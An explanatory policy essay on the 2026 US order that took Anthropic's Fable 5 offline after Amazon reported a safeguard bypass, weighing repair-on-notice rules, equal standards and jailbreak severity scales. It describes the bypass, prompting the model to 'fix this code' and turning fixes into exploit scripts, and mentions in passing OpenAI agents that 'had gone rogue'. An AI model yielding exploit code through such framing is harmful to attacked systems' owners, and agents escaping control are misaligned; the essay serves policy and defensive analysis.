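Withdrawing a model also does permanent damage, including the loss of time that defenders can't recover. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said the halt cut into a short period when defenders could use Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. Alex Stamos, who wrote the security experts' open letter against the order, said companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States because they no longer trusted American models to stay available.

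In June, no one outside the government knew that the restriction would be short. The order applied "until further notice", and in mid-June prediction markets gave only about a 55% chance that Fable 5 would be back by 1 July. Officials who defend a restriction as reversible should have to say in advance what will end it, because otherwise customers have to plan as if the model may never return.

### If no safeguard is perfect

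The main objection to this view is that every model can be breached, so if any breach justifies taking a model offline until its safeguards are sound, no model can stay online. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* argued that the accusation of a jailbreak mostly showed how little officials knew about the technology.

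Some officials had an answer, though they never developed it. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the level Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration first. Such a rule bars only the most capable models, and someone could defend it openly by arguing that if a model is a cyberweapon with its safeguards off, and no safeguard holds, perhaps the public shouldn't have it.

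That position is coherent, but it is an argument against releasing Fable 5 at all. The Amazon bypass would add almost nothing to it, because everyone already knew that someone would find a bypass. The position would also ban most new leading models once other developers reach the same level.

Tying the duty to a developer's promises also gives developers a business reason to promise less. A company that blocks a wide range of security questions will suffer more breaches than a rival that answers them freely, because the rival has no block to get past, and under such a rule each breach could lead to withdrawal. Defenders of the order can avoid this problem by basing the duty on what the model can do, so that a developer can't escape it by building weaker safeguards.

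### Repair on notice

A narrower rule keeps most of what is persuasive here. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened". On that account the government restricted the model because of how Anthropic responded to the breach. Written out as a rule, it might go like this:

1. Whoever finds the bypass gives the developer enough detail to reproduce it.
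2. The developer gets a deadline to block the technique and its obvious variants. The deadline is shorter when the bypass exposes something worse.
3. An independent tester tries the technique again.
4. The government restricts the model only if the developer refuses, misses the deadline or fails the retest, and it lifts the restriction once the repair passes.

A developer can meet this standard because "repair" means stopping a known technique, which doesn't require proving that no other jailbreak exists. The retest also replaces the complaint about a "lack of seriousness", which no company can disprove, with a result that both sides can check.

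The rule is still strict. A developer could not leave a bypass open just because GPT-5.5 gives the same help, or because the developer thinks the breach is minor. If Anthropic had the details from Amazon and spent the time arguing that there was nothing to fix, it would have broken the rule, even if it was right about the danger.

By most accounts of that Friday, the government would also have been in the wrong under this rule. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence, and 90 minutes is very little time to build and test a new classifier. The rule also would not have restricted Mythos 5, because the breach was in Fable 5's safeguards.

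Some repairs will do more harm than good. A developer can block a strange string of characters without anyone noticing, but a classifier that reliably stops people from using "fix this code" to find security holes will also stop some of them from fixing their code. For a breach like that, the developer should be allowed to offer evidence instead of a repair, for instance by running thezvi's experiment and showing that the technique gives an attacker no additional help.

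The rule also leaves the model online while the developer works on a repair, when news of the bypass may be spreading. Thezvi thought the order indefensible, but he would go further than repair on notice here. He believes the White House needs the power to have a model like Fable 5 taken offline for a good reason, and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency. He thinks Anthropic should have shut the model down first and asked questions afterwards, partly to set a precedent for future requests with better grounds.

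He makes an exception for a request that is plainly a pretext, because a company that complies might never get its model back. The company would have only minutes to judge whether a request is a pretext, on a phone call with officials who won't say what the threat is. Complying would be much less risky if the pause expired after a few days unless the government produced its evidence.

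## The case for restricting a model only when the bypass adds danger

In June, the government asked whether someone had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Many security professionals thought it should have asked instead what the bypass let an attacker do that he couldn't already do with other tools. If the bypass adds nothing, they argued, taking the model offline stops no attacks and takes a useful tool from honest users.

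In steps, the argument is:

1. The reason to withdraw a model over a bypass is to prevent the harm that attackers would do with it.
2. Attackers who lose one model will move to another that gives them the same help for about the same effort.
3. Other available models do give the help that this bypass unlocks.
4. Withdrawing the model therefore prevents little harm.
5. Withdrawal also takes the whole model from every legitimate user, at great cost.
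6. A measure that prevents little harm at great cost is disproportionate, so nobody should withdraw this model over this bypass.

The dispute depends on step 3, an empirical premise that testers have to check separately for each bypass. If a bypass does give attackers something new, step 3 is false and the argument is no longer a reason against restricting the model.

### Who can switch to another model

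If GPT-5.5 is as useful to attackers as Fable 5 is, it should be as useful to defenders too, and defenders then lose little when Fable 5 is withdrawn. The experts who signed the open letter against the order seem to contradict themselves on this point. They wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but they also complained, as quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

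Both claims can be true if defenders lose more than attackers when the model goes offline. Suppose the model's full ability at security work rates 9 out of 10, its best rival rates 6, and an attacker using a bypass can reach only 5. If the model goes offline, the attacker switches to the rival and loses nothing, while a defender who had full access drops from 9 to 6.

This reply is much stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5. Anthropic's vetted partners had access to nearly all of Mythos 5's hacking ability and lost it. Fable 5 blocked so much security work that, as CyberScoop reported, professionals joked on launch day that they couldn't get it to do basic defensive tasks. Its users lost a strong general model, but it had not been giving security teams much specialised help.

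Defenders may also be slower than attackers to switch models. Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, says in SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access* that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not". A bank has to vet a new supplier, and its rules may forbid a Chinese one, while a criminal can change models in an afternoon. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reported the claim that the Chinese company Zhipu AI was already filling the gap with its GLM-5.2 model. The order was then three days old, so hardly anyone could have measured how many users had moved.

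### If one narrow jailbreak were enough

In its 12 June statement, Anthropic also made an argument that doesn't require comparing models. It said that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. If one such jailbreak is enough to recall a model, every model qualifies for recall, and the standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the order arrived, and it then stayed offline for about 18 days. If every later bypass took as long to find and resolve, the model would be available to the public about one day in seven, and few companies would build a product on it.

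Anthropic's argument convincingly refutes the rule that any narrow jailbreak justifies withdrawal, but officials never announced a rule that broad. Under the Mythos-level threshold that one official described to Axios, GPT-5.5 could stay online however many narrow jailbreaks people found. Releases could also continue under a rule that required developers to repair jailbreaks when notified. Anthropic's argument doesn't identify which jailbreaks do justify withdrawal, whereas the substitution argument picks out those that give attackers something new.

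### Moussouris's review

Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read the Amazon report, gave the most detailed defence of this view in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first programmes for paying outsiders to report security flaws, and she co-wrote the international standards for disclosing them. She sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

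Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion before the government imposed the controls, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Anthropic therefore chose its own reviewer, and in June no other outside expert had published a reading to compare with hers. Some officials seem to have discounted her for a worse reason, her politics, which have no bearing on whether she described the report correctly. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat".

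The Amazon researchers had asked Fable 5 to "fix this code" and then turned its fixes into test scripts by hand. "That is not a guardrail bypass," she wrote. Finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is what defenders do every day, and she considers it the most valuable thing an AI model can do for them. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed, calling the episode absurd because security holes are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix.

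Moussouris also argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". A model has to find a hole before it can repair it, so training the model not to reveal holes will make it worse at repairing them.

Both claims go a little too far. Anthropic had good reason to adopt her description, yet it calls the technique a bypass and concedes that Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit one flaw. The two accounts may describe the same scripts, since a common way to test a repair is to attack the program and see whether the attack still works. If so, each script is both a test and an exploit, and only the user's purpose makes it defensive. Anthropic also reports that its new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, which suggests that the behaviour can be fixed. Moussouris was right that a fix would have a drawback, because the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests.

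Anthropic's rules come close to her view. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company considers debugging and patching benign. It treats finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find as lower-risk work, which it doesn't aim to block entirely. So Anthropic applies a version of the substitution argument when it decides what its safeguards should stop.

### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the experts' letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. By Monday 15 June about 100 people had signed, according to Kahn, including staff at Nvidia, Google, Zoom and Sophos. The signatories wrote that AI had been finding bugs and producing working exploits "at superhuman levels since last year". Many said they used other models for such work every day, and they named GPT-5.5, Opus, Sonnet and Kimi 2.7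 as comparable. They disagreed about whether governments should regulate AI, but iTnews reported that they agreed any regulation should come through scientific evaluation and open, democratic rule-making.

The signatories' daily experience is good evidence that other models can find flaws and write exploits in general, but weak evidence about the Amazon bypass, because Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the report. She treats this as a strength, saying they were convinced that "whatever the paper says, it is not worth kneecapping our defenses". But someone who wants to restrict a model only when a bypass adds danger needs to know what the paper says. The dozens of practitioners in CyberScoop's article are mostly these same signatories, so they aren't a second, independent group.

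The signatories say models like Mythos 5 aren't uniquely good at hacking, but Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. If Anthropic is right, the substitution argument can't justify restoring access to Mythos 5. Restoring it might still be justified on simpler grounds, because the Amazon report was about Fable 5's safeguards and Anthropic had already vetted the people using Mythos 5.

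Stamos told Axios he thought the White House was alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", code that demonstrates a flaw. Attackers can use proofs of concept as blueprints, but security teams need them to understand what to protect. He said only the Mythos models could turn them into fully autonomous attacks. Nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and get back every security bug, he said, and Amazon wasn't claiming they could.

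This partly answers the worry that a small breach might hide a large one, because Stamos names abilities that he thinks the bypass did not unlock. He offers no test of whether an attacker could get the same results by asking the model to "fix this code" for one kernel file after another.

### The Wassenaar comparison

Moussouris had seen export controls restrict defenders before. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on which exports of weapons and dual-use technologies to control. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces how the group came to regulate hacking tools. During the Arab Spring it emerged that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the group to add controls relating to "intrusion software", which roughly means software that evades or defeats a computer's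 defences to take data or run outside commands.

The new controls covered the systems that deliver and operate intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The technology category was broad enough to include the proofs of concept that researchers send one another to explain a flaw.

When the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to apply the controls in 2015, security companies objected. Their central point, according to Wiggin's *United States to renegotiate controls on intrusion software*, was that professionals build proofs of concept with the same tools hackers use to plan attacks. The department received almost 300 comments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), and many commenters feared that the rule could cripple legitimate research. The department dropped the proposal, and the United States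 went back to renegotiate the controls.

The other members refused narrower language in 2016 but accepted it in December 2017, with Moussouris advising the American delegation. The revised text exempts technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. It also limits the software controls to tools for "command and control" of intrusion software. In October 2021, the Commerce Department published a rule that adopted the revised text and added an exception allowing most exports unless the buyer or intended use is suspect.

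The comparison supports her main point well. Officials aiming at attackers wrote a rule that also covered defenders, because both groups use the same tools. American officials learned this from public comments before the rule bound anyone in the United States, a chance nobody had in June.

The history gives less support to her demand that the government simply lift the controls, because Wassenaar's members narrowed their controls but kept them. That is a precedent for an order with exemptions for defenders. Such an exemption would be harder to write for a chatbot. A researcher who reports a flaw to a software company can show who she is writing to and why, whereas Fable 5 receives three words and some code from a stranger who may not own the code. The exemption would probably have to depend on who the user is, as access to Mythos 5 already did.

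Moussouris also claimed that restricting the models does "nothing to impede attackers". The Wassenaar episode can't show that, since the objections concerned the burden on defenders, so she needs step 3 to support the claim.

### Does the same help favour attackers?

Help that is equally available to attackers and defenders may still benefit attackers more. Kahn notes that attackers could also use the Amazon technique to spot flaws, and an attacker needs only one. The defender has to fix all the serious ones and then get customers to install the fixes. A hospital that puts off an update stays exposed, however quickly the vendor wrote it.

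Supporters of wide access reply that one repair can protect millions of machines, and that defenders who start early can fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them. In August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* urged organisations to use this "defenders' window" while it lasts. OpenAI sells the models it wants defenders to use. Neither side in the Fable dispute has published a measurement of whether defenders or attackers gain more.

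The substitution argument applies whether the model's help favours attackers or defenders. If attackers can get the same help from GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable 5 won't reduce their advantage, even if it is large. A large advantage would be a reason to ask whether any public model should give this kind of help.

### Who makes the comparison

The published evidence for step 3 in this case comes mainly from Anthropic's own tests on rival models, which nobody independent has replicated. Anthropic's supporters can fairly criticize the government for not repeating the tests, since it had the Amazon report and the rival models were on public sale. But Anthropic could also have published its prompts and success rates, which would have helped attackers little because the flaws were already public or planted.

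Step 3 also has to be true when the decision is made. Moussouris wrote that many foreign and open-weight systems "will match Fable and Mythos capabilities within months". For any ability those systems still lack, this is an argument about how long a restriction would be useful. A few months might be enough to repair some important software.

### When every developer can point to the others

People who hold this view can accept their critics' point that a rival's flaw doesn't excuse one's own, because their argument is about when to withdraw a model and developers should still fix the flaw. Anthropic, for example, blocked the Amazon technique while maintaining that it exposed nothing dangerous.

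The criticism is harder to answer when several models share the weakness. Suppose five models give the same dangerous help. If a regulator withdraws one, attackers use the other four, so by the substitution argument that model should stay online. The same reasoning applies to each of the others, so all five stay online, even though withdrawing them together would have prevented real harm.

If one of the five is an open-weight model, withdrawing the other four may achieve little, because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. Moussouris makes a similar point about systems that American export controls can't reach. If all five run on their developers' own servers, the regulator can avoid the problem only by judging them together. Anthropic called for something close to this on 30 June, with rules "applied equally across frontier model developers".

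## The case for one standard applied to every developer

Two days before the government's order took Fable 5 offline, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that officials should have the legal power to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. Consistent with that position, Anthropic complained in June that officials had acted against one company without published criteria, not that they had such a power. Supporters of a single standard accept the power but want it bound by rules that apply equally to every developer.

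### Amodei's proposal

Amodei wants AI models trained with more than a certain amount of compute to be tested and audited, much as the Federal Aviation Administration tests and audits planes. A qualified third party would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only over those risks and in light of that assessment, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

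Anthropic (2026) published the details alongside the essay in its Advanced AI Framework. An agency could act if a developer skipped the required reports or evaluation, if the evaluator lacked independence, time or access, or if the assessment found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards on. It could seek fines or a ban on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic offers legislators several ways to restrain the agency:

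- The agency would have to sue to get a remedy. In an emergency it could act provisionally, and the measure would lapse if no court upheld it.
- It could not act on its own assessment of the risk, only on the listed violations.
- It would have to hold "all covered models of equivalent capabilities to the same standards", and developers could challenge it in a fast-track court review.

Legislators could pick among these, so a law could follow the framework and still leave out equal treatment.

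The June order would have failed most of these tests. Officials relied on their own evaluation and did not go to court. But the equal-treatment clause would have helped Anthropic less than it appears to, because it protects only models of *equivalent capabilities*. Both officials and Anthropic rated the underlying model's hacking ability above any rival's, so a regulator could have applied the clause consistently and still restricted Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5.

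### OpenAI's objections and its call for national rules

OpenAI had asked for common rules eight days before Amodei did, but its plan included no power to block a release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend fixes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) saw this as a sharp difference between the two companies' plans.

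Later that month, OpenAI got far more supervision than it had proposed. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. He called this "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI publicly presented the arrangement as voluntary, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to making it the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

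Approving customers one at a time also lets officials favour some over others. An approved bank gets a better security tool than a rejected competitor, and neither knows why. If the government published its criteria, OpenAI could check customers against them itself, and a rejected bank would have a basis for appeal.

In September, OpenAI went further when Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements on the handful of companies that build the most capable systems, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop. The call came after some of OpenAI's own agents had gone rogue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

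Lehane did not say who could order a company to stop. He still pointed to the June blueprint as the path to a federal law, and under that blueprint CAISI couldn't give such an order. So OpenAI and Anthropic agree that every developer should face the same tests, but OpenAI hasn't accepted that an outsider should be able to keep a model off the market if it fails them.

### What equal rules buy

Published criteria let a developer find out before launch whether its model is likely to pass. Even after the government had helped to test Fable 5, Anthropic didn't know which test result would lead to the model being restricted. A developer also needs to know who has to approve a launch before it can set a date. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had already shared its GPT-5.6 plans with senior officials when Commerce Secretary Lutnick phoned Altman to warn him against going ahead without sign-off from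 more agencies.

Equal rules also stop companies from gaining customers just because nobody has reported their model's weakness yet. When one model goes offline, its customers move to competitors, whose models may have the same weakness. This gives each company a reason to look for flaws in the others' models and keep quiet about its own. If a finding against one model led to tests of all of them, a company that reported a rival would have to expect the same test on its own model.

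A rule worded the same for every developer can still treat them differently. Suppose the rule is to restrict any model that, when its safeguards are bypassed, gives attackers help they can't get elsewhere. The first model to reach a new level of hacking ability fails. Once that model is back online, or someone publishes an open-weight model that is as capable, a second company can release an equally dangerous model and pass, because attackers can now get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's framework avoids this because it is based on how much risk a model poses, regardless of what else is on the market.

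The third benefit is that people may be more willing to look for flaws and report them. After what followed the Amazon report, researchers may hesitate to disclose a bypass if doing so could take away a tool that they and millions of others use. Developers may also hesitate to invite outside testers. Anthropic has since opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit Fable 5 jailbreaks. But it has also promised to notify the government of significant ones, so a report to the company may reach the officials who can suspend the model. The worry is reasonable, though there is no direct evidence yet that anyone has kept a flaw quiet because of it.

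Treating developers equally would not by itself remove researchers' fear of reporting a weakness, and could make it worse. If the rule suspended every model with the weakness, a single report could take five products offline, and a researcher at one of the five companies would be reporting her own employer. Researchers can report freely only if reports usually lead to repairs rather than suspensions.

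### When the accuser has a stake

Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power as well as investing in it, as Rozenshtein pointed out. Axios said the episode raised the question of why Amazon would do such harm to a company it had put so much money into. Amazon's investment makes it a credible witness in one respect, because an investor loses money if officials believe its warning, while a competitor would gain customers. If any of the five other companies that reportedly called officials that week sold rival models, the warnings from those companies deserved more suspicion than Amazon's.

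It is also unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. Fortune cited a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. If officials did ask, they had already chosen whose model to examine. A regulator who asks for flaws in one company's product will get evidence against that company, and even accurate evidence can mislead the regulator about how the company compares with its rivals.

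A regulator that ignored every interested party would have few informants, because the people able to test these models are mostly investors, customers and competitors. Anthropic's framework bars anyone with a financial interest in a developer from serving as its independent evaluator. That would rule out Amazon, but a company can report a weakness without being the evaluator. A sensible procedure would let anyone report a bypass if they disclosed what they stood to gain or lose. A tester with no stake in the result would then repeat the technique on the reported model and its rivals, including any sold by whoever reported the bypass.

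The developer's defence needs the same check, since Anthropic relied on its own tests. It is also drafting its severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. If that scale becomes the official standard, the accuser and the accused in the June dispute will both have helped to write it. Regulators will need the companies' technical knowledge, but someone without a stake should decide how severe a jailbreak must be before regulators act.

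### All online or all offline

A rule that treats every developer alike doesn't settle what to do when all of them have the same weakness. A regulator could follow it by leaving every model online or by restricting every one.

Anthropic took the lenient side in June when it rejected the order's standard on the grounds that it would halt new releases across the industry. Someone on the strict side can agree that the standard would cause a halt and conclude that releases should halt if every leading model will give attackers seriously dangerous help. People who already want a pause in AI development would welcome that result.

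A good argument for a single standard is that companies have little reason to be the first to fix a weakness if it stops counting against them once their competitors have it too. A common deadline, with restrictions on every company that misses it, gives them all a reason to fix it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, comes close to this position. It objects that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks, though this objection stops short of demanding that every model be taken offline. Under a law that did require adequacy, a company with an inadequate model could not defend itself by pointing out that its competitors' models were also inadequate. The group also described the June measures as a de facto licensing scheme. The Mythos-level threshold that an official described in June would have a similar effect.

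Both companies accept that stricter rules may become necessary. Amodei writes that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and would then need tougher measures than he now proposes. Lehane says that if developers can't meet a safety bar without slowing down, they should slow down. They disagree with the strict side about how dangerous today's models are.

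CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding ones gained little support, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This may reflect what legislators will vote for more than which rule is right.

The better choice depends on the weakness. If Anthropic's tests are right, a strict rule applied to the Amazon technique would have taken even small, cheap coding assistants away from millions of people to withhold help that programmers use every day. But if a bypass got several companies' models to explain how to make a pandemic virus, leaving them all online because they were equally bad would be indefensible. A common standard therefore has to specify how much danger is too much, because treating developers equally doesn't settle where that limit should be.

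### Starting with one company

Defenders of the order can reply that regulators have to start somewhere. A food inspector who finds rats in one restaurant closes it that evening, even though she hasn't seen the other kitchens on the street. If she had to inspect them all first, the infested restaurant would stay open for weeks, and treating every restaurant the same would not make diners any safer.

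In June, officials had a report about one model and no common standard to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that OpenAI's proposed regime still lacks most of what it would need, including definitions of thresholds and bodies to assess models. Waiting for Congress to pass a rule that covered every developer could have taken years. Lehane argues that waiting too long is a greater risk than passing imperfect laws, and the same reasoning supports acting on imperfect evidence.

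Restricting one company first is defensible on the first day, but it becomes harder to defend every day after that. Officials could have tried the Amazon technique on GPT-5.5 and other public models that weekend. A government that restricts one company first should start testing the others at once, say when it will finish, and let the restriction lapse if it misses the date.

### The case against any shutdown power

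Some critics would deny the government this power even if it promised to apply it evenly. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* warns of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules that keep competitors out. It compares Amodei's plan to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. Open-weight developers have the most to fear, because their releases can't be reversed and a regulator that wants that option will be reluctant to allow them.

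Anthropic's framework partly addresses this objection by covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. No small startup meets that test, but a well-funded challenger would, and it would have to start paying for evaluations and lawyers just as it began to threaten the incumbents.

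Other critics think an approval agency would be slow and clumsy. David Sacks, who defended the June order, accuses Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Amodei himself concedes in his essay that regulators often lack the information they need, and says that under a rigid list of safety requirements, the least important ones could easily take up 95% of a company's compliance work.

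The government used export rules to force the withdrawal of an AI model, although no law set out when it could withdraw one for safety reasons. Refusing to legislate, as in Sacks's position, would leave officials with that improvised power and no required tests, deadlines or duty of equal treatment. Anyone who wants the government to have no shutdown power would have to remove the export controls too.

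Opponents can answer that an improvised power is at least awkward to use, and that a proper procedure would make shutdowns routine. The June order did draw a bipartisan letter from Congress within a week, and it lasted only 18 days. But before it ended, officials were already approving OpenAI's customers one by one, also without a new law.

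## How to measure what a jailbreak adds

A rule that treats every developer alike needs a common measure of how dangerous a jailbreak is. Without one, officials and developers will argue about severity from scratch each time, as they did in June. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

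### The four axes

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far one successful jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 means that the output matches a human expert's work, or greatly speeds up experts, and could do severe harm. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out what works.
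- *Breadth* is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort someone who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack. A technique that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

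Two of the axes involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain depends on whether the output helps skilled hackers, while ease of weaponisation depends on how skilled someone has to be at prompting language models.

Assessors score capability gain first. If it is zero, they rate the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise they add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise that level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has already led to something grave, such as the discovery of a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software; nobody can fix the jailbreak soon; or it becomes much worse when combined with another jailbreak.

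The stop at zero corrects a problem with adding scores. If each point on any axis triples the danger, adding points amounts to multiplying risks, and a jailbreak with four points is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as dangerous as one with none. But a zero on one axis only multiplies the danger by one, so it doesn't cancel the points on the others. Without the stop, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new would still look serious if it was broad, easy and public.

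This makes the choice between 0 and 1 for capability gain very important, because a broad, easy, public jailbreak gets a high total with a 1 and no total with a 0. The rule against lowering a level is a sensible precaution when developers score their own products, but it gives little protection against a developer that scores the gain as 0 and stops scoring.

A total also doesn't show what produced it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) criticises the common practice of reporting only how often an attack succeeds, and warns that any single indicator can obscure what each factor contributed. It recommends reporting harm, cost and success separately, and plotting success against the number of attempts. Even a technique that works only 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, if the attempts are independent.

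### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a logging tool built into a vast amount of software. In its hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw.

If a jailbreak technique reveals Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool or model can find the flaw, the capability gain is high. The assessors then score the other three axes and add up the results. If the technique reveals only Log4Shell, its breadth is 0, which lowers the total. But a new critical flaw in widely used software is one of Anthropic's reasons for raising a level, so the assessors can raise it to compensate.

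If the same thing happened today, the capability gain would be zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The assessors would stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the baseline (the set of tools assessors compare it with) has changed.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

The table applies the draft to the Amazon bypass of Fable 5, once using Anthropic's assumptions and once using the government's. The government's assumptions come mostly from David Sacks's public post because officials published no assessment.

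| Axis | Anthropic's premises | The government's premises |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker public models find the same flaws and write the same exploit | 4: attackers get the expert-level hacking ability of Mythos 5 |
| Breadth | Not needed | High: that ability covers many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not needed | Middling: the prompt was three words, but people turned the fixes into test scripts by hand |
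| Discoverability | Not needed | 0 while the technique is confidential, full marks once it is public |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4, with the power to raise the level if the total falls short |

The two sides disagree about capability gain. They could agree on how hard the technique was to find and use, and they would differ on breadth only because they disagree about how much of the model's ability the bypass released.

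In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 with its classifiers working performs about as well on hacking tasks as Opus 4.8. With the safeguards off, the underlying model scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 in those tests on skills such as exploit development. A bypass should be scored by how much of that extra ability it releases, from zero for none to a high score for all of it.

Anthropic's reproduction tests covered only what was in the Amazon report, so its finding that the jailbreak added nothing is provisional until someone tries the technique on flaws that other models can't find.

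It also matters what the exploit can do, because exploit code can be anything from a harmless demonstration to a finished weapon. *CyberDualEval* (2026) provides a four-level score for how much work remains to turn a model's answer into a real attack. A level 3 answer gives a general, reusable way to exploit a flaw but doesn't carry out the attacker's final aim. The score doesn't depend on the flaw's severity, so a bare demonstration of a terrible flaw can score low. Officials would learn more from scoring Fable 5's exploit code than from knowing only that the model wrote an exploit.

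An assessor who is unsure about capability gain shouldn't average the possible levels. Suppose each level is five times as serious as the one below it, with CJS-1 counting as 1 and CJS-4 as 125. A one-in-ten chance of CJS-4, with CJS-0 otherwise, gives an expected harm of 12.5, which is between CJS-2 (5) and CJS-3 (25). Averaging the levels gives 0.4, which rounds down to CJS-0. The draft has no place to record this uncertainty, though an assessor could use it as grounds for raising a level.

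Katie Moussouris argues that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. On Anthropic's scale, the lack of a near-term fix is a reason to raise a jailbreak's level, so her argument helps Anthropic only if the jailbreak adds no capability.

### The industry version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's framework.

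The Forum's four factors are capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, and assessors score each from 0 to 3. Capability gain matters most and limits how much the other scores can change the result. A zero for capability gain means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, but the Forum stresses that developers should still deal with it through their ordinary policies. For example, a jailbroken model that helps flood a website with traffic may score zero because criminals already sell that service, but it would score higher if its attack were better than the ones on sale.

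The top score for capability gain, a 3, has a different definition from Anthropic's. A jailbreak gets it if the model can then attack about as well as it could with no safeguards. This definition fits the June dispute because Sacks claimed that the bypass gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. Testers could check that claim by running the bypassed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same tasks.

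The Forum advised people not to rely on version 1.0 of the framework yet. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks and has invited comments until 21 December 2026.

The Forum's founders sell the models that its framework rates, so they have an interest in low scores. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raised this objection to Anthropic's draft and proposed that an independent standards group such as OWASP, which publishes security guidance, should own the scale. The newsletter's author helped found a rival scoring project at OWASP, so he isn't neutral about who should own it.

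### Why software flaws need a different score

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Log4Shell has had a CVSS score of 10 since 2021, but a jailbreak that reveals the flaw today would be CJS-0.

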